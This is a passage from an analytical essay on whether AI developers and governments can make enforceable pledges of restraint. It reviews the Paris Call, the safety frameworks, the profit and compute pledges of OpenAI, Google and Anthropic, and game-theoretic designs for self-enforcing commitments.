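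The signers make one much firmer commitment, promising "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. This means little in a country with no such standards, but it would gain force if the country adopted some, without anyone amending the text.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that it lacks teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and stricter wording might have driven away some signatories.

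The published versions of the Paris call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and describes the statement as still open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, published a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies, without Sakana AI. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the areas where signers want immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. This last difference has little practical effect because the word appears in a summary of the discussions, but the parties to a contract would need to know which text they had signed.

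### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor lacks similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

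Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 permitted the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, or was only "on track to imminently pass" it. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

The reasoning behind both clauses is that one careful company can't do much good once a careless one has released the same capability. But if a company rates its own safeguards at 10 and a competitor's at 4, it can drop its own to 5 and still keep a promise to remain stricter. A third company can then point to two competitors with weak safeguards. A forecast is also easier to dispute than a release, because the company can act on a forecast before anyone knows whether it was right.

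The same kind of clause would be much more dangerous in a pledge not to dominate others. A government might promise restraint unless a rival threatened to catch up. Since any rival that keeps doing research might catch up one day, the winner could invoke the exception whenever it liked. Limiting the exception to an armed attack would be safer, because other countries could observe one.

### Who would deliberate, and until when?

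Altman promised democratic processes in which AI labs will not make the key decisions alone, without specifying who else will take part. The others might be American voters, the world's governments or a random sample of ChatGPT users.

The choice of assembly matters a great deal, since China and India have about a third of the world's people but only two of the 193 votes in the United Nations General Assembly. A winner that could choose the participants after learning their views would have a further advantage. Suppose it can choose among three kinds of assembly, each with a 40% chance of supporting its plans. If their views are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one will support the plans, and the winner can then call that one the democratic process. Real assemblies would probably agree with each other more often, which would make the advantage smaller, but the winner could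 also keep designing new ones.

The promise has no starting date either. A winner might say that deliberation must wait until the world is safe, and then decide for itself when that is. Until then it would govern alone, and its choices about weapons, space or the design of new minds could settle questions it had promised to leave open. To prevent this, a pledge would have to list what the winner may not do in the meantime.

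Ending the deliberation is harder to arrange. If the winner can end it at will, the participants will be afraid to reach conclusions the winner dislikes. If nobody can end it, a deadlock leaves the winner in charge indefinitely. A fixed deadline would help only if the pledge specified what happens when the participants miss it. For example, control of the most important systems could pass automatically to a body that the winner did not appoint. The winner would then have a reason to help the participants agree, but participants who expected to do well under the new body would have a reason to stall.

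### When loose wording helps

Nobody could have written a complete and correct AI pledge in advance. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and he now considers the worry misplaced. If OpenAI had promised never to release a model that powerful, it would have been bound by a rule that protected nobody. A precise pledge about transformative AI could easily contain worse mistakes.

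Loose terms can also help an agreement last. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner model governments that agree to lower trade barriers but can't foresee how hard their own industries will press for protection. An escape clause lets a government suspend its obligations for a while if it accepts a penalty. A government under severe pressure can then return to an agreement it might otherwise have abandoned. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable when the future is uncertain, provided that using them carries a penalty.

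The earlier example of a self-enforcing pledge shows why the penalty matters. The winner gives up 40 per period in return for cooperation worth 60, with a discount factor of 0.9. If an emergency raises the loss from keeping the pledge to 200 in one period out of ten, the winner keeps a rigid pledge in ordinary periods but breaks it at the first emergency, which comes in the tenth period on average. Cooperation then ends for good.

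An escape clause could instead allow the winner to skip its obligation in any period by paying the others a penalty:

| Penalty for using the escape clause | What the winner does |
|---|---|
| 20 | Pays it every period, because this is cheaper than giving up 40 |
| 70 | Keeps the pledge in ordinary periods and pays in emergencies |
| 150 | Keeps the pledge in ordinary periods but breaks it in an emergency |

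Any penalty between 40 and about 114 sustains the agreement. The other parties don't have to check whether an emergency is real, because the winner would lose money by inventing one. But this works only while the winner still values their cooperation.

The phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris Call is loose in a different way, because a developer gives up nothing by invoking it and decides for itself when it applies. Courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", and these work tolerably well because someone other than the defendant decides what is reasonable.

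### Redrafting the promise to stop

OpenAI could make its promise to help a rival much harder to escape without predicting how AGI will arrive. A new version might read:

> If a majority of a five-member panel finds that a listed project is ahead of OpenAI and more likely than not to build AGI within two years, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it within 30 days of the finding. OpenAI chooses one member of the panel, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware choose two each. The panel meets every three months, and each January it lists the projects that qualify as safety-conscious. "Stop competing" means that OpenAI begins no training run larger than its largest so far. "Assist" means that OpenAI offers the project half of its computing capacity at cost. OpenAI may change this clause only with the panel's consent.

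| Change | Escape it closes | Escape that remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Will stop" replaces "a typical triggering condition might be" | Calling the case untypical | Disputing the estimate |
| A panel makes the estimate every three months | Disputing the estimate or never making one | Exaggerating OpenAI's own progress to the panel |
| The panel lists suitable projects in advance | Finding fault with a rival's values once it is ahead | Ignoring a new project that is not yet on the list |
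| The clause defines stopping and assisting | Offering only token help | Improving models without larger training runs |
| The panel must consent to changes | Publishing new principles without the promise | Moving the work to another company |

The definition of AGI is as vague as before, but this matters less because OpenAI no longer interprets it. More drafting could close some of the remaining loopholes. The clause could give the panel the right to inspect OpenAI's systems and add projects at any meeting, and it could bind any company that acquired OpenAI's models. A limit on training runs would be harder to fix, since nobody knows which methods will matter in five years. The panel could update the limit, but then OpenAI would have to trust the panel with more of its business.

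OpenAI might refuse to sign a pledge this strict unless it could withdraw. The pledge could let it resume competing after paying the other project a large sum, which would be more honest than a promise it could reinterpret without paying. The other project might also refuse OpenAI's help, and competition law might forbid such a deal between two leading developers.

OpenAI could still ignore the panel. But it would have to keep this promise before anyone has won the race, while courts are still more powerful than AI companies. If the clause were part of a contract that someone had the right to enforce, a judge could order OpenAI to comply. After the race, a winner could ignore both the panel and the judge.

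## How AI developers have treated their pledges so far

AI developers have already had to decide whether to keep some promises, although none has won the race. Like the historical cases, this record is observational evidence. It can't show how often developers keep their word, but it shows which promises lasted and what had changed when others did not.

### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a system. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that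 each company had met each one. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13% |
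| All 16 | 53% |

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. A zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. This limitation matters most for model weight security, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it.

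Other scores are probably too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they made no models that generate either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

The companies did best where a promise served their own interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and none met the indicator about helping citizens understand AI. Rewards for reporting flaws were an exception, with an average score of only 34% even though companies have an obvious interest in publicising such rewards.

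Wang and colleagues could not tell whether signing changed what companies did. They suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments. None of the commitments required a company to give up a large part of its profits or its lead, so the promises below are a harder test of whether developers keep their pledges.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it promised to cap what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit that controlled the company would get everything above the caps.

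By 2025, keeping its cap on investors' returns would have made it much harder for OpenAI to raise money. SoftBank, for example, could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept control and received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. Altman had said in May that the cap made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

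The table compares what the nonprofit would eventually receive under each arrangement if the caps totaled $1 trillion, an invented figure. It excludes the nonprofit's right to extra shares.

| Total returns to all owners | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
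| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares than under the profit cap unless total returns exceed about $1.35 trillion, so OpenAI's new promise is more generous than the old one if the company is moderately successful. But the cap was meant for the case in which one company won almost everything, and in that case the public would lose most of what OpenAI had promised. Altman justified removing the cap by saying this case had become unlikely, which doesn't mean the cap would be unnecessary if it happened.

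OpenAI did keep one part of its old structure, the nonprofit's control of the business. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the restructuring.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for work on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead the work. Because the promise covered a fixed amount, its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, that share would fall to 2%.

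However, chips were scarce, and OpenAI also needed them for its products and new models. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the work, reported that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work into its wider research, which was a reason to disband the team but did not explain the missing computing power. The company could have argued that it still had three years to deliver, since the pledge had no yearly schedule. Succession may also have played a part, because Sutskever had lost much of his influence after voting to remove Altman in November 2023. Either way, OpenAI put more urgent uses of its resources ahead of the promise, even though keeping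 it would have taken a smaller and smaller share of them.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded by publishing a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

In February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it had pledged not to pursue. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead AI development. They said Google would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

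Keeping the pledge would have ruled out some military work. That July, the Pentagon awarded Google and three other AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, although some of that work would have been allowed under the old rules. Even the full amount was tiny for a company with annual revenue of about $350 billion, so money from these contracts can hardly be the whole explanation.

Employees' loss of leverage may explain more. Google made the promise when its engineers were hard to replace and some were resigning. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. This fits the theory that a promise weakens when the people it was meant to satisfy lose leverage, but Google's leaders may instead have changed their minds about military work after Russia invaded Ukraine.

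### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic committed in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary, but the policy contained an exception, which Anthropic widened in 2024 to cover cases where competitors were careless. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

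Anthropic kept important parts of the policy. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), having to comply led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests at reasonable cost.

Anthropic also adjusted the requirements as they came due. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of safety tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. The month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, although employees with access to the weights are among the people best placed to steal them.

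The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. It also moved some of its most demanding safeguards, including protection against theft by foreign states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Keeping the promise might have meant pausing for an unknown period while competitors continued.

Anthropic's stated reasons were that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a RAND report for the claim that the strictest of these standards was "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

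Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop. But they also think that even a doubtful promise put more of Anthropic's reputation at risk, because openly breaking it would have drawn far more attention from the public and regulators than a report explaining why the company went ahead will.

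Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals it calls "nonbinding". It had completed two of the goals by April 2026 and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, finished a third in October, almost three months early. The third was to build an internal system at least as good as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. These are real achievements, though Anthropic chose the goals and judges its own progress.

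On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this judgment on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Under its 2025 policy, a very similar threshold required safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if it could not provide them. The policy of February 2026 removed that obligation less than nine months before the announcement and instead required Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its own list.

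### A delay that Anthropic had not promised

Twenty days after that filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security.

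Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. He called this an experiment. The law he proposed for the whole industry would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects:

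| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, mainly because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects the model slightly underestimates this effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it used the same project's model, so its result isn't an independent check.

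Critics called the measures inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland's estimate is right, though, the delay does little for safety and barely reduces Anthropic's lead, so it would be weak evidence of what the company would do if caution required a large sacrifice.

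Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record share sale on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have already known about the delay, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) says the company's prospectus mentioned what is probably the same delay.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and might be using its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

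Anthropic was under pressure when it acted. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the day before the share sale, critics published a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, which has more than 1,000 signatories. But Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September and promised to give independent evaluators access much like that of employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says this work has begun, so Anthropic started to keep that promise within about two months.

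He also makes a much larger promise in the same essay, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Outsiders cannot tell when that condition is met, because it depends on what Anthropic believes.

### When the government rejects the limits

Anthropic kept another promise at the risk of losing its largest government customer. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. When Anthropic would not drop its demand, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work.

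Courts have disagreed about whether the government can designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found a designation parallel to the Pentagon's to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

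The dispute is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a loss to keep its word. Anthropic could survive this loss, as its later share sale showed. But keeping the promise did not force the military to accept the same limits, because the military could buy from other developers. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after the dispute became public.

The appeals court's reasoning is more troubling for pledges of restraint, because the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A developer that promises to prevent its AI from dominating other countries needs that ability to keep its promise. If its government treats the ability as a threat, the developer may have to choose between keeping control of its models and working with the state. A more determined government might take the models.

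### Reneging, competition, learning and the law

Competition is the reason companies give most often for revising a promise. Breaking a promise because rivals have made it too hard to keep is still strategic reneging, since the company is responding to changed incentives. But if competition is the real cause, some promises should become easier to keep after the race.

Suppose a safety measure would set a developer back 10 units through slower progress and another 40 because rivals would overtake it. A winner without rivals would lose only the 10. A pledge to share profits, by contrast, is most expensive for a winner. Anthropic might therefore behave better after winning than its safety record suggests. OpenAI's removal of the profit cap could be an early sign that it would retreat further from sharing profits.

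Companies also revised some pledges because of what they learned. Anthropic, for example, found that its tests were less decisive than it had expected. A company that revises its rules only because it is learning should sometimes make them stricter. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it allowed the trust that helps oversee the company to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Still, the most important revisions at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all removed an obligation that was about to become inconvenient. This timing does not prove that inconvenience was the reason, because companies also learn most about a requirement as it comes due.

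A better test is whether a company that withdrew a promised sacrifice offered a comparable one in its place. OpenAI came closest when it gave the nonprofit a definite share of the business instead of an uncertain windfall. Anthropic's new reports are useful, but they are a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. Google offered only general principles.

Developers have faced legal pressure both to keep their pledges and to abandon them. Such pressure helped preserve the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, while the Pentagon used its legal powers against a company that kept its limits. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. This requirement could encourage companies to promise less, and Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy the next month. However, Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with SB 53,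 so the law gave it less reason to weaken the voluntary policy.

No AI developer has yet held anything close to a decisive strategic advantage, so these promises have not been tested under one. Anthropic has grown from a small laboratory into a company that investors valued at $1.5 trillion, but it and its competitors still need staff, customers, chips and the tolerance of governments. OpenAI has never acted on its pledge to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it instead. No developer has had to hand over a windfall either, and OpenAI removed its profit cap while it was still losing money.

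## Features that could make a pledge enforce itself

Promises tend to fail in a few recurring ways, which suggest four questions to ask about any safeguard:

1. Does it still bite at the moment of victory, when others have the least to withhold?
2. Can the winner undo it alone?
3. Can the winner and the people it protects waive it together, perhaps because they have no better choice?
4. Does it survive a change in the winner's values or leaders?

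Some safeguards change what the winner would gain from each choice, while others remove a choice. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a penalty a "soft" device and burning one's boats a "hard" one. Hard devices are more reliable if the winner's values change, because they work whatever the winner wants, but they are also harder to correct if they turn out to be a mistake.

### Asking for less, and taking it early

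The simplest safeguard is to promise no more than outsiders' leverage over the winner can enforce (T ≤ δL). This needs no new institution, and a new leader has the same reason to keep the pledge as the old one. The safeguard fails if the winner stops needing other people.

Others may be able to delay the point at which a laboratory no longer needs them. Chisik (1998) models countries that lower their trade barriers gradually. As they specialise and build factories to serve a particular partner, they have more to lose by falling out, so they can sustain lower and lower tariffs. A laboratory that relied on foreign chip plants built for its own designs would similarly have more to lose by falling out with its suppliers, at least until its AI could replace them.

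Collecting early also helps. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation worth 5 per period can support a payment of 4.5 every period or a single payment of 45 now, provided the others go on cooperating afterwards. Both have the same present value, but the single payment leaves the winner with no later payments to withhold.

It also matters whether the developer gives away cash or shares. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion gives away $10 billion in cash and then becomes a thousand times more valuable. The gift is then 0.01% of what the developer is worth. If it had given away a tenth of its shares instead, the recipients would own shares worth $10 trillion. Because shares gain value as the developer does, they help with a problem Forethought raises about deposits, which is that nobody can put wealth into escrow before they have it.

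The winner could still undo such a transfer. It could halve the recipients' stake by issuing as many new shares as already exist and giving them to insiders, or it could move its best model to another company. The recipients therefore need votes and a veto over such changes, but force can overturn votes. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* cites military coups in Latin America that aimed specifically to reduce redistribution.

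### Growing in step

A transfer made before victory is much safer if nobody becomes strong enough to take it back. Forethought suggests that rival powers could agree to grow in proportion to each other, with each ready to retaliate if the other pulled ahead. They would then have to keep many small promises instead of one enormous one. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation to keep their promises.

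Inspections have to become more frequent as AI speeds up the construction of computing power. Suppose that two countries have agreed to double their computing power each year, and that a threefold lead would be decisive. If a country that cheated could quadruple its computing power in a year, a yearly inspection would catch it with a twofold lead, and its rival could still respond. If AI then sped up construction so much that the cheat could grow eightfold in a year, a yearly inspection would catch it with a fourfold lead, which would already be decisive. Inspecting every six months would bring the lead at discovery back to twofold.

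Cold War arms control is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arsenals by satellite and later by on-site inspection. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty they also limited their missile defences, so that each remained vulnerable to the other and had less to gain by attacking. But missiles are easier to count than improvements in software, and Forethought warns that a country might develop the decisive technology in secret.

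The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* supports limiting how much anyone can gain by winning, because a smaller advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. In the model, countries are also more inclined to race when they are certain that superintelligence is possible, so an agreement to grow in step may become harder to reach as AI improves and that certainty grows.

### Paying in instalments

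Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study partners who can increase their cooperation but never reduce it, such as enemies who destroy weapons they can't easily rebuild. Irreversibility protects what each side has already given, but it also means that a victim can punish a cheat only by refusing to give more. The partners therefore can't move to full cooperation at once, because neither would have anything left to withhold.

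In one of their examples, the best level of cooperation is 1 and the discount factor is 0.8. The best the partners can do is start at 0.4, move to 0.5 and then take ever smaller steps. They reach about 0.69 after ten rounds and approach 0.8 but never pass it. They can't reach 1 because, near full cooperation, another step adds little to their joint gain, while skipping it still saves a partner a noticeable amount.

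If a pledge is paid in instalments, those due before victory matter most, because a winner has little reason to pay the rest. Suppose two developers give each other 1% of their shares every month. If one stops giving, the other loses at most one month's gift, and if one wins after 30 months, the other already owns 30% of it.

The swap would also weaken their motive to race. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, once each owns more than a quarter of the other, neither gains by racing while the other holds back. Until each owns half, though, both might still race out of mistrust. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) develops this idea of trading parts of one's reward, but leaves open how to enforce the trade. Competition law might also forbid the swap.

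Small steps can also help partners learn about each other. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models partners who don't know whether the other will betray them. In the model, only a relationship that starts small satisfies a strong condition for surviving renegotiation. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

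*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives less reason for hope. It argues that if the stakes keep rising, most agents will be honest while the stakes are low, regardless of what they plan to do later.

I think both can be right, depending on how fast the stakes grow. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cheat does better by waiting if the gain from betrayal grows by more than about 11% per period. If it grows more slowly, the cheat may betray its partner early, when little is at stake. The prize in an AI race could grow much faster than that, in which case a developer's record of keeping small promises would be weak evidence of what it would do after winning.

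### Why deals with an end date unravel

Rivals might prefer to bind themselves for a limited time. Forethought suggests that a first agreement cover only resources that will be useful within, say, 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. They might not have signed without that provision.

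However, an end date gives each side a reason to be as strong as possible when it arrives. In the earlier bargaining example, two sides with fallbacks of 20 divided 100 equally. Suppose that, shortly before the deal expires, either can spend 8 on military preparations that raise its fallback to 40:

| | B does not prepare | B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not prepare** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 52 |
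| **A prepares** | A gets 52, B gets 40 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

Each side does better by preparing, whatever the other does, so both prepare and waste 8. If A expects B to start preparing in the final year, A may start a year earlier to get ahead, and B can foresee that too. The deal can then unravel backwards from the final year.

If a treaty has no fixed end but lets either side leave after a long notice period, neither side knows in advance when it will end. The end date is set only when one side gives notice, so the notice period should be longer than the other side would need to catch up.

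### Deposits that the winner would forfeit

With escrow, the winner hands something valuable to a third party and forfeits it by breaking the pledge. It is hard to decide when to return the deposit, because an aggressive government could behave well until then and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest housing a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. The United States could use the chips remotely for as long as it liked, so it would never need them back. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them.

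The power-shift problem applies to deposits too, including chips. If a country keeps half its computing power abroad and its total doubles every year, the deposit will be only about 3% of the total after four years. The country would have to promise to keep adding to it, but others could see whether it kept that promise before anyone had won. Patell and Guest also mention historical artefacts, which AI can't make more abundant, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to recover them.

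The winner might also take its deposit back by force. In the signalling game, an aggressive State A would gain 80 by dominating State B, so a secure deposit of 80 is enough to deter it. If A has a 60% chance of recovering the deposit, the deposit must be worth 200, and if the chance is 90%, it must be worth 800. The host could make recovery harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, since A would then have to strike B and the host at the same time.

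### Penalties that nobody has to impose

An automatic penalty would apply even if the victims preferred to forgive the winner. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had something close to this. If a participant reported a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed the legality of this. But the United States, the stronger side, faced no comparable penalty when it left the agreement in 2018. An AI pledge needs a penalty that works against the strongest party.

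A penalty must also be large enough to deter a breach. *Trade Agreements with Limited Punishments* (Lockwood and Zissimos, 2002) shows that countries can never reach free trade if they may respond to a breach only by withdrawing equivalent concessions, the harshest response that World Trade Organization rules allow. A pledge that let others withhold only as much as the winner did would have the same weakness.

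AI could make automatic penalties more powerful. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that would cut off power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The main doubt is whether the owner could disable the switch or build other data centres without one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar problem for commitments that rely on changing an AI agent's weights, because the user could shut the agent down.

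False alarms are dangerous too. If a system has a 2% chance of misfiring each year, it has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 years. Giving people the power to override the system could prevent some of these accidents, but the winner could then pressure them to use that power.

### Joint enforcers and missing options

Two powers could instead build an enforcer together. Forethought describes an impartial, AI-controlled military force that would uphold a treaty between the United States and China. Any force strong enough to restrain both countries would give great power to whoever captured it. Forethought hopes that the AI controllers could be tamper-proof and easy to inspect, but nobody knows how to guarantee either property against an opponent with better AI.

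*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a more modest shared system that would only check whether the parties were sincere. It would need far more computing power than any of them had, and would have to keep growing as they grew, so it might use up more resources than the parties gained from trusting each other. Rivals could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, so that separating would hurt them all.

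The most thorough safeguard is to make domination impossible even for a winner who wants it, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure. A country could build AI that lacks the necessary abilities or refuses to use them. It could also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to believe that these limits worked and that no secret system lacked them. They might more easily trust a weapon that shuts down outside a certain territory, since it only has to detect its location, not determine who started the war.

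The simplest form of foreclosure is for nobody to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. It therefore proposes an agreement led by the United States and China, each of which would want assurance that the other had no secret project. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A delay can't make an eventual winner keep its word, but it would allow more time to transfer shares and votes while everyone still had leverage.

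### From a bare promise to a layered design

Suppose a founder promises that, if her company wins, half of it will belong to a fund for people around the world. Owning the whole company after a win would be worth 100 to her, so she gets 50 if she keeps the promise.

A prospective winner's bare promise to share the gains from AI lacks four features that could help it enforce itself. It gives her no reason to pay once she has won, and she can withdraw it with an announcement. The intended recipients have no power to refuse a smaller share, and her successor may feel free to ignore the promise.

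She could give the fund half the shares and votes now. To break the promise, she would then have to move the technology to a new company. Suppose the move would have a 60% chance of success and would leave her with nothing if it failed. She could also place a third of the company's computers in countries that belong to the fund. If she cheated, those countries would keep the computers, and she would lose a third of the company's value.

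| Design | What she expects from breaking the promise | Does she keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare promise | 100 | No |
| Computers abroad only | 67 | No |
| Shares and votes only | 60 | No |
| Both | 40 | Yes |

Both measures are needed, and together they are enough. To make the arrangement hard to waive, the chief executive could require seven of the fund's ten member countries to approve any change. The countries would also have a reason to enforce the pledge, because they would gain the computers. A new chief executive with the same interests would face the same incentives.

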